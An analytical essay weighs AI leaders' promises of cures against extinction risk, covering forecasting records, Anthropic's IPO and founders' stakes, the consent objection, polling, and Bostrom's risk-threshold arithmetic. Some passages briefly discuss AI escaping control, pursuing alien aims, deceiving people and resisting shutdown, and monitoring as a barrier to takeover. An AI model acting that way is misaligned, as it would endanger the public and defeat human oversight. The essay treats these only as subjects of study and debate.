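Sceptics have also made bad forecasts, usually by expecting too little of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a forecasting tournament how likely it was that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave this a probability of 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that the typical expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on such tests. Naam, himself a sceptic about runaway progress, admits that forecasters have repeatedly made this mistake and that he could be making it too.

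So a critic can't dismiss Amodei's "powerful AI" just because it sounds implausible. But forecasters can be good at predicting what AI will be able to do, such as win an olympiad medal, and bad at predicting its effects on people, such as cures for disease. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who in 2021 published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong in direction, as he has conceded.

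The same thing happened in genetics. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, in 2003, but much of the medicine that people expected from it came late or hasn't come. Someone who had doubted the promised treatments would have been largely right, even though the sequencing succeeded.

The sceptics' poor record of predicting AI capabilities is therefore only limited evidence that the promised cures will arrive. It is a reason to think powerful AI is more likely to arrive within Amodei's timeframe, which his forecast depends on, but it is little help in predicting how long trials will take or who will be able to afford the drugs.

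Some dangers of AI may face fewer delays than the cures. A company has to test a drug for years before doctors can prescribe it, but a criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid needs no approval. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks, like benefits, arise when people put AI to use, which gives governments and companies many chances to step in. This is less reassuring about a system that escapes its makers' control during development than about a product somebody chooses to release, because the system could do harm before anyone had decided to use it.

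## The argument that the promises serve the people who make them

Amodei promised an end to most disease by about 2036, but Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A promise like this can bring in money years before anyone knows whether it will come true, so critics suspect that AI leaders would make it either way.

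### How a promise pays before anyone keeps it

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about a future technology change what people do today. Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) takes a central idea from Mads Borup and colleagues: promising a technology attracts money, skilled staff and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

Belief in a promise can do more to speed up AI than to speed up cures. If enough investors believe that powerful AI is coming, they will fund the data centres, and it may arrive sooner as a result. They could also fund more Alzheimer's trials, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether a treatment works, because the disease progresses slowly.

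The promise helps with hiring, since an engineer with several offers may prefer the company that says it is curing cancer. It can also make politicians more patient with the companies. Barkett notes that Altman and Amodei both write about helping people in poor countries. This makes delay look like abandoning those people, so critics have to justify slowing down, when otherwise companies might have to justify their speed.

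Most hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether the product works. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI attracts "deep hype", which lasts longer because its promises are too vast and distant for anyone to check. A company that promises advanced AI can redefine the term or ask for more time, whereas one that promises a better insulin has little else to offer if it fails.

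That describes Altman's undated remark about curing cancer with enough computing power. Amodei did give investors a deadline, but it is ten years away, which is a long time in the stock market. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's founders must wait at most a year before they can sell their remaining shares. They could therefore sell about nine years before anyone can say whether Alzheimer's has become a thing of the past.

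### Four moves in two essays

Barkett compared *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words that Altman published in September 2024, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared the next month and is ten times as long. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which means reading closely for how a writer's wording builds authority, and found the same four moves in both essays:

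- **Disclaiming prophecy while prophesying.** Amodei wrote that he was put off by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicted that the human lifespan would double.
- **Presenting AI as inevitable.** Altman listed the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then described "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination had always been there.
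- **Absorbing risks into an optimistic frame.** Altman raised the loss of jobs, then pointed out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implying that the firm is indispensable.** Amodei mentioned Anthropic only twice and never mentioned its competitors or investors, but he described a future that seems to need a company like his.

Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith or say their forecasts are wrong. Rival companies have good reasons to sound different, so Barkett thinks the essays are alike partly because both men are building a technology that few outsiders understand. Writing such an essay also helps make a chief executive someone people consult about the future.

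Two essays are not much evidence for a claim about the position of AI companies in general. The two companies are also too closely connected for the comparison to be a strong one. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Amodei and his co-founders worked at OpenAI before starting Anthropic, so he and Altman may have picked up the same way of talking about the future there. Barkett accepts that imitation may explain part of the similarity. Barkett also has no data on readers, so can't tell whether either essay led anyone to buy shares, take a job or drop an objection.

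The same moves could appear in a promise that came true. A doctor raising money for a polio vaccine in 1950 might have warned against false hope, called the vaccine the next step after smallpox, conceded that trials would be hard and mentioned that her laboratory needed funds. She would have been right about polio. Spotting the moves shows a reader how a writer is trying to persuade, but the reader still has to check the biology to judge whether the promise is realistic.

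The charge of absorbing risks also fits Altman better than Amodei. Barkett thinks Amodei's list of what slows research mainly makes his numbers look calculated. That criticism is fair for his tenfold speed-up, which was a guess. But the same list led him to doubt that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, so it did restrain his forecast.

### What the promise-makers own

Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, 5.6% above the price the company sold them for. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder holds about 240 million. The other figures come from Canelakes, who relies partly on TechCrunch's estimates.

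| Holding | Approximate value at $87.64 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each founder's shares | $21 billion | Founders have pledged 80% to charity, but can change their minds |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no date for paying the money out |
| Shares that employees have pledged to charity | $21 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
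| Shares Anthropic will add to match those pledges | $49 billion | Longer-serving staff get three shares for each one they pledge, newer staff one |

The founders together sold just over 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU. Those shares brought in about $1.9 billion but were little more than 1% of what the founders owned, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on the share price.

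If they keep their pledges, they will give away about $112 billion at the offer price and have about $4 billion each left. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Anthropic also keeps control of the Public Benefit Fund, which it set up as a company rather than a charitable foundation. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that this structure makes transparency voluntary.

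Even a binding pledge would leave the founders with a reason to talk up the share price. Every extra dollar per share adds about $2.2 billion to what the fund and the founders' pledges could give away. Anthropic's board may also add 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set level. A founder who cares only about fighting malaria therefore has as much reason to excite investors as one who wants to get rich. The pledges are some evidence that the founders mean well, but they don't make the forecast of cures any more reliable.

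The people best placed to notice that a promise is inflated often own shares that would fall if they said so. OpenAI, which is still privately held, is reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its non-profit foundation owns 26%, a stake worth about $130 billion in 2025. More than 600 current and former employees have sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, an average of roughly $11 million each.

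### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to list its shares, apart from xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), presents both the benefits and the dangers of AI as reasons for the company to exist. The founders wrote in a letter to shareholders that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). The company also said AI could cure diseases and raise productivity in every part of the economy.

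Anthropic calls its aim of benefiting humanity its "Company Purpose". The phrase appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But the company also wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". About two weeks later, Amodei told investors on video that cancer and Alzheimer's would be relics of the past.

Lawyers put sentences like the one in the prospectus into every share offering, because investors can sue over a document that misleads them. The sentence shows how little Anthropic would guarantee when lawyers were checking the document, but it doesn't show that the company secretly doubts the cures.

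Anthropic was more specific about some of the dangers. It told investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that models that help build their successors might pass on hard-to-detect faults. It also makes judgement calls about which models are safe to release and can't promise to get them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

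### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch too

Some critics think warnings about AI help to sell it, just as the promises do. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful. According to Prospect, the industry's optimists and pessimists have more in common than it seems, because both "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power".

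According to Prospect, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complains that the news media credulously treat people from the industry as experts on AI while putting critical voices in the "sceptics box". On this view, a frightening forecast gives a company the same authority that Barkett thinks a hopeful one does. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that governments which write rules for "a future fantasy" will neglect the power that companies have now.

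The New Republic applies the argument to Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling it "a pitch deck too", meaning a presentation to investors. The magazine argues that calling AI the most consequential technology in history warns the public but also tempts investors, and that describing Anthropic as careful is a moral claim that also criticises its rivals. If China is catching up, it adds, investing in Anthropic can feel patriotic. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared.

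The timing proves little. Investors had almost certainly been discussing a deal of that size before they read the essay, and Anthropic's revenue growth gave them another reason to buy. Revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Warnings can also be bad for business, because they encourage governments to regulate AI and may frighten customers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that before the company's listing, some investors were nervous about growing public hostility to AI and a possible crackdown by Congress. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. That statement was about accidents, but a chief executive who keeps predicting disaster may stir up the same hostility even if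 no accident happens.

Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That would be an odd use of money if the warnings were only advertising. It makes more commercial sense if the company expects rules it can accept. A Los Angeles Times columnist has argued that the regulation the big AI firms propose amounts to self-regulation. A rich company can also afford to comply with rules that might put a small competitor out of business. One would have to compare the rules the group supports with those that would cost Anthropic most to know whether the campaign is self-serving.

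Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because if talk of extinction attracted investors, the company should have put plenty of it there. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment mostly as a routine problem and plays the danger down "quite a lot". Critics could reply that the warnings are meant for recruits, politicians and journalists. That may be true, but then the warnings don't explain why investors paid.

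The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who had nothing to sell. Bostrom was warning about superintelligence in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

The argument is also too easy to apply. If a critic treats both hopeful and frightening forecasts as advertising, and would treat silence as concealment, then nothing a chief executive said could count in his favour. The critic is no longer using the executive's statements as evidence, and so can't cite them as proof of a sales pitch.

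### Beliefs that came before the money

Defenders reply that many of these people believed in AI's promise long before it could make them rich. This is plainly true of Kurzweil and of DeepMind's founders. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* offers weaker evidence about Anthropic's founders. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, recalls that he and Amodei shared a car as doctoral students and spent the journey discussing which charities do the most good. The story is about charitable giving rather than what AI can do, and Kaplan told it in 2025, when Anthropic was already a large company.

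Money can help sustain a belief that it didn't create, so it may still influence people who held their beliefs before there was money in them. A person who became convinced in 2010, for good reasons, that AI would cure most diseases ought to reconsider if the trials of the 2020s disappoint. Reconsidering is harder for someone who owns $21 billion of shares whose price depends partly on whether they were right.

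The promises could be inflated even if everyone who makes them is sincere and money changes nobody's mind. Suppose 100 scientists honestly estimate how long AI will take to cure most cancers. Their answers range from 5 years to 50, and the average is about right. The optimists are the most likely to start companies, and investors give the most money to those who expect results soonest. The public then hears mainly from people who say 5 or 10 years.

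The New Republic is also willing to grant that the leaders are sincere. It argues that they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because employees would leave, investors would sue and China would carry on. The point about investors applies less to Anthropic than to most companies. According to thezvi, the founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them if they decide to slow down. If they thought the next model was too dangerous to build, they could hold it back even if the share price fell. But thezvi infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

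## The objection that others bear the risk without consent

Even if Amodei is right about biology, cares nothing for money and would share the cures with everyone, he would still be endangering people who never agreed to the risk. Critics can make this objection while believing every promise, and some of them very much want the promised future.

Yudkowsky spent several years hoping to build AI as quickly as possible. He and Soares now argue, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that hurrying would kill everyone and destroy the benefits.

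### Cures that nobody would receive

They predict that today's methods would produce a superintelligence with alien aims, partly because of how engineers make AI. They see AI systems as "grown, not crafted", as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation.

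AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the example of a system trained to win people's approval, which could go wrong if drugging people one day became the surest way to win it. Such a system could be capable of curing Alzheimer's and still have no reason to do so.

If so, nobody can accept a risk of extinction in exchange for cures, because there would be no cures. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delaying a safe superintelligence would cost lives, but reply that an unsafe one "kills exactly the same people". They would rather speed up gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI systems for medicine. They advise people who can't wait to have their brains preserved, in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. This hope is as speculative as anything the companies promise, since nobody has revived a preserved brain.

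Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty is premature. Like Barnett and his co-authors, he doubts the comparison between training and evolution, and he thinks a misaligned system might fail to take over if other AI systems monitored it and laboratories had better security. But he adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and the objection from consent depends only on that weaker claim. The objection matters most if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to be certain, because some people would want to take a gamble on everyone's behalf if it might succeed.

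### How builders get used to the odds

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people keep building something they call deadly because the field has grown used to extreme risk, and that greed is not the main reason. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, at least 10,000 times the limit for a bridge, and pointed out that this leaves a 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine.

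A profession can get used to danger without any bad motive. In the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists seem to have considered this rate low because other surgical complications were more common. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards and cut deaths by a factor of a hundred.

Yudkowsky and Soares also blame attachment to a favourite solution and the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how hard a project will be. Their example of such attachment is Musk, who hoped that an AI built to seek the truth would be safe. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they quote his admission that his chatbot, Grok, had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". They suspect that some leaders repeat the warnings without ever picturing their own friends dead.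 They think people who took the danger fully to heart in 2015 didn't start AI companies.

As they partly admit, much of this is guesswork about other people's minds. Many inventors' confidence has also turned out to be justified. The point about who starts companies is stronger because it doesn't depend on such guesses, though it applies equally to people who devote their careers to warning about AI. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, adds that companies that have already spent billions may carry on because they don't want to waste the money.

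### The taxi and the drawbridge

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is more interested in whether the builders may accept the risk for everyone else than in why they accept it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to rise. Any sensible passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two of his closest relatives.

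Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. Altman's decision affected eight billion people, nobody could reliably estimate the danger and, unlike the driver, he hadn't asked the people at risk for their consent. Häggström thinks all these differences call for more restraint. The number of people affected is a less clear reason for it, because AI might also do far more good than saving five minutes. If one passenger were bleeding to death, jumping the bridge might be worth a 1% risk, but the driver would still have to ask the other passengers.

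GPT-5's release killed no one, but that is little evidence for or against the argument, since a driver who took that jump would land safely 99 times in 100. The builders of the atomic bomb also took a risk that did not materialize. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and judged it very unlikely, but their report still called further work "highly desirable". The first test took place in July 1945 with some doubt remaining and without anyone asking the rest of the world for consent.

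In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands the risks and agrees before a doctor acts. Häggström sees that we can't simply apply this standard to a whole population. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that people who can't opt out haven't given informed consent. But if each person could veto a project, almost no large project would go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks AI companies need this consent even if nobody dies, because success would transform every job and institution.

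In 2026 Häggström applied this objection to Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery" for a fatal condition and under some assumptions favours launching at a 95% risk of disaster. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly counts how long and how well people would live and neglects what they want. He expects that an ordinary person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000. A defender could reply that she misjudges her own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that would probably kill the people it is meant to help.

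Bostrom said he was working out the implications of a person-affecting view and leaving future generations for later work. Häggström finds this too convenient, a way to disown the conclusion if anyone complains. That criticism is a little unfair, since a doctor can calculate that an operation is in a patient's interest without intending to force it on her. But a politician who treated Bostrom's calculation as permission would be like a doctor who operated without the patient's consent, and Häggström is right that the paper needed to discuss consent.

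Häggström also thinks *The Adolescence of Technology* shows that Amodei sees himself as a hero leading humanity to safety and might not stop to ask for others' consent. The essay's rousing last paragraph is weak evidence for this, and Amodei called for a slower pace later that year. Häggström's stronger complaint is that Amodei cites his experience to dismiss theories of doom without explaining what it taught him about those theories. Without that explanation, voters can't use his experience as a basis for informed consent.

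### Surgery on a crowd

A patient with a failing heart may accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. She receives the benefit and bears the risk, the surgeon can tell her how earlier patients did, and she can refuse. Suppose instead the only treatment is a gas that would heal every failing heart in the city but has a one in ten chance of killing everyone there. The surgeon would be wrong to release it just because his patient agrees.

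Bostrom could reply that everyone in this city is ill, since ageing will kill nearly all of us, but some people have much longer left than others. A 10% chance of dying today would take an average of six years from a 20-year-old with sixty years left, but only six months from an 85-year-old with five years left. The 20-year-old could also wait a decade for a safer gas. And some people would face the danger without ever being able to afford the treatments that AI discovers.

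Adding up everyone's gains and losses hides who bears the losses. Imagine a factory whose medicine gives 1,000 patients ten more years each, while its fumes kill ten neighbours who would each have lived another forty. The patients gain 10,000 years and the neighbours lose 400, but the neighbours get none of the years gained. A woman can risk her own years to gain more of them, but a stranger's extra years don't make up for the ones she loses. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

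The objection still allows some risks to other people. Speeding ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians, but most pedestrians would accept that risk because they may need an ambulance themselves and because the drivers are trained and have rules to follow. A risk is easier to justify to the people who bear it if they also stand to gain and someone is keeping the danger low.

Company law makes it easier for investors to gain from risks that fall on others. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put in, but they don't owe the company's unpaid debts. Suppose investors put $1 trillion into a company with a 90% chance of making them a $2 trillion profit and a 10% chance of going bankrupt after doing $50 trillion of damage. On average, the investors gain $1.7 trillion, but the world as a whole loses more than $3 trillion when the damage to everyone else is included.

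This argument applies best to disasters that people survive, such as an AI system shutting down hospitals and power grids. If humanity went extinct, the shareholders would die too and no court would be left to hear a claim, so the threat of being sued can't deter anyone from risking extinction. AI leaders are risking their own lives along with everyone else's. But Anthropic's founders also stand to gain billions, while a farmer in Malawi faces the same danger and may never see any of the benefits.

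### What people say when pollsters ask

Polls can partly test Häggström's claim that most people would refuse the trade. The consultancy Bryson Gillette ran the most relevant one, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% said developers should go ahead only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16% favoured leaving it to normal business or building it as fast as possible.

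The institute is not a neutral party, and the description told respondents that critics warn of "extreme risks", though it also mentioned "enormous benefits". The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* encourages independent researchers to run more such studies. Several polls in 2026 asked related questions:

- Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it.
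- YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most people wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.
- AP-NORC asked adults about the speed of AI development, and 64% called it "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible dangers of AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.

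These results are consistent, because someone can want a ban on superintelligence and still want AI that reads X-rays. Many people also want the benefits. In the 2025 poll, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to.

None of these polls measured the highest chance of extinction that people would accept in return for cures, so they can't confirm Häggström's guess that most would refuse even 1%. They also cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the people whose consent he wants.

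It is also unclear whether the answers are well informed. In the 2025 poll, 79% of those who scored highest on a quiz about AI's current abilities saw possible extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48% of those who scored lowest. But the quiz gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so worried people may have scored well partly because they were worried. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that knowledge makes people more cautious. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. People who really expected to die would probably rank it higher.

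### Which demand for consent survives

The simplest version of the objection is that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their permission. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people do this whenever they drive to work or chat to someone while carrying flu, and concludes that the dispute must depend on the numbers. He is right that this version fails. The size of the risk does matter, since a motorist with a 10% chance of killing someone on each trip would lose her licence, however urgent the trip. But driving also differs from building superintelligence in that most people who face the danger from cars benefit from them, and voters can change the speed limit.

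Permission for one release also can't count as permission for the whole series. Häggström notes that a 2% risk may sound tolerable for one new model, but companies would take it again for the next. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be just under half.

A harder objection from defenders is that people who are dying now never consented to delay. If a majority of healthy people votes to wait, a patient may lose her only chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Many might refuse, but some would surely accept. Another answer is that a patient who may die without a new kidney still has no right to take a stranger's, and doctors don't need her consent to leave the stranger alone.

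That answer assumes causing a death is worse than allowing one. Barnett doesn't find this distinction compelling, so he doesn't accept the duty the critics appeal to. But his case for speed rests on the interests of people alive today, so their informed refusal would be evidence that he has misjudged those interests. He could say they misunderstand the medicine or the danger, but that would be a reason to explain it to them and ask again.

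Haste and delay both affect people who haven't agreed to them, so neither side can demand unanimous consent. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and a company that profits from one of the answers is a poor choice. A government that voters can remove has a better claim to decide, but most of the people at risk can't vote in American elections, and even a world majority could gamble with the lives of those who voted no. A majority's approval would be more defensible if developers made the risk as low as they could and those who opposed the gamble shared in the benefits.

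The defensible demand is that no company should take a substantial risk of killing everyone on its own authority. A public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, whose signatories included five Nobel laureates, came close to this. According to Transformer, it called for a ban until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". It didn't specify how much support would be enough. But such a rule would give no single person a veto and would not restrict narrow medical systems. And if well-informed people around the world voted to take the risk, critics could no longer cite lack of consent as a reason to stop it.

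## How large a benefit would have to be to justify a given risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated how many years of life people already alive could gain from superintelligence. His formulas show that the promise of a very long life can justify almost any risk if the alternative is never to build superintelligence, but that it is a poor reason to hurry.

### Forty years against 1,400

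Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in any year is about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the risk threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe at which building the technology still counts as worthwhile in a given calculation. If success would give people *L* years, the threshold is 1 − 40/*L*.

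A smaller promise justifies less. If superintelligence only raised the 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. Amodei's lifespan of 150 years comes in between, since a person of 33 would have 117 years left and the threshold would be 66%. (Amodei has not used his forecast to defend a risk of that size.)

All these figures assume that a successful launch brings the extra years. Suppose it has only a chance *q* of bringing the 1,400 years, and otherwise people live their usual 40. They can then expect 40 + 1,360*q* years after a success, and the threshold becomes 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360*q*).

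| Chance that success brings 1,400 years | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

By this reasoning, someone who is 99% sure that the promise is false should still accept a 25% chance that everyone dies, so showing that the promise is doubtful does not defeat the argument. But a 1% chance of living for 1,400 years justifies about eight times as much risk as a 0.1% chance, and nobody can tell those two chances apart.

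It is also easy to make up for weak evidence by promising more. To justify a 10% risk, a promise of 1,400 years needs about a 1 in 300 chance of being true, while a promise of 14,000 years needs only about a 1 in 3,000 chance. Pascal's wager, which offers an infinite prize, has much the same fault.

Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, though his simple model treats that as an even bet. He therefore also tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. With his middle estimate of that decline, which comes from health economics, the highest risk worth taking for a certain 1,400 years falls only from 97% to 93%. For a 1% chance of 1,400 years, it falls by more than half, from 25% to about 11%.

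### Wealth justifies less than longer life

A promise of abundance usually justifies much less risk than a promise of long life. The economist Charles Jones compared the two in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs, and a planner decides how long to run it. At a risk of 1% a year, forty years of growth would come with a 33% chance of extinction. Jones found that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that people should tolerate far more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

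If each doubling of income makes a year of life better by a tenth of what a year is worth today, ten doublings would make everyone about 1,000 times richer and each year twice as good, which would justify a risk of up to 50%. But if the first doubling adds a tenth and each later one adds only half as much as the one before, no amount of money could make a year more than 20% better, and the justifiable risk would never rise above 17%. Giving people 80 years instead of 40 would justify a 50% risk even if nobody got any richer.

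Musk has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%. Even by his own estimate, the "universal high income" he promises might not justify the risk, depending on how much people would enjoy the money. The income would be worth more to the very poor, partly because they could buy clean water and medicine, which would help them live longer.

### Launching now or next year

Most people who want superintelligence could wait a year while researchers make it safer, so they don't have to choose between having it today and never having it.

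About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of humanity a year. By a simple count of deaths, waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. The threshold drops to about 0.7 points if the risk today is 10%, because the people who die during the wait would have had a 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway.

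The length of the promised life hardly affects this result, because people hope for the same long life whether or not they wait. Bostrom assumes a higher death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years if people's yearly chance of dying stays constant. At that rate, research would have to cut the risk by about 2.3 percentage points. The next table uses his death rate and a starting risk of 10%, and also counts the ordinary year of life that people get while they wait.

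| Years of life after success | Risk threshold for launching now instead of never | Cut in risk that makes a year's wait worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 0.6 points |
| 117 | 66% | 1.4 points |
| 1,400 | 97% | 2.2 points |
| 14,000 | 99.7% | 2.3 points |
| Endless | 100% | 2.3 points |

Going from 1,400 years to eternal life raises the required cut by only about a tenth of a point. So once the promised benefit is large, making it larger adds almost no reason to launch sooner. Anyone who wants to hurry has to show that another year of research would achieve little, as Barnett tries to do.

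The two death rates differ because Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Most people alive today are young enough to expect to live for decades, so far fewer will die next year than he assumes. His average of 40 remaining years of life is reasonable, but his model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

An average also hides differences between people. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would gain from waiting only if the wait removed all of the launch's 10% risk. For a healthy 20-year-old, almost any improvement in safety would be enough. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should bring the date forward.

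### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom also calculated the best launch date if research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion every year. A yearly fall of 10%, for example, would cut a 20% risk to 18% after one year. The table shows some of his results. The figures in brackets apply to people who discount future years of life, valuing each year 3% less than the one before.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
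|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now (now) | Now (never) | Now (never) |
| 1% | Now (now) | Now (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |
| 90% | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) | 1.9 years (1.9 years) |

Without discounting, the longest waits come when research makes the technology safer at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, people soon have a safe system and needn't wait. If it is very slow, they gain little by waiting and keep dying in the meantime.

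If a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice without discounting is still to launch at once. A year of research would cut the risk by only half a percentage point. At the assumed death rate, 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have saved half of them on average, so waiting would do more harm than good. At today's real death rate, however, waiting would do less than 0.4 points of harm for half a point of safety, so people should wait.

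The shorter delays are just as sensitive to the assumed death rate. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months. With a death rate of 1%, a little above today's to allow for the ageing of people now alive, it gives more than eight years. So his general finding that the best delays are modest depends partly on an unrealistic assumption about when people die.

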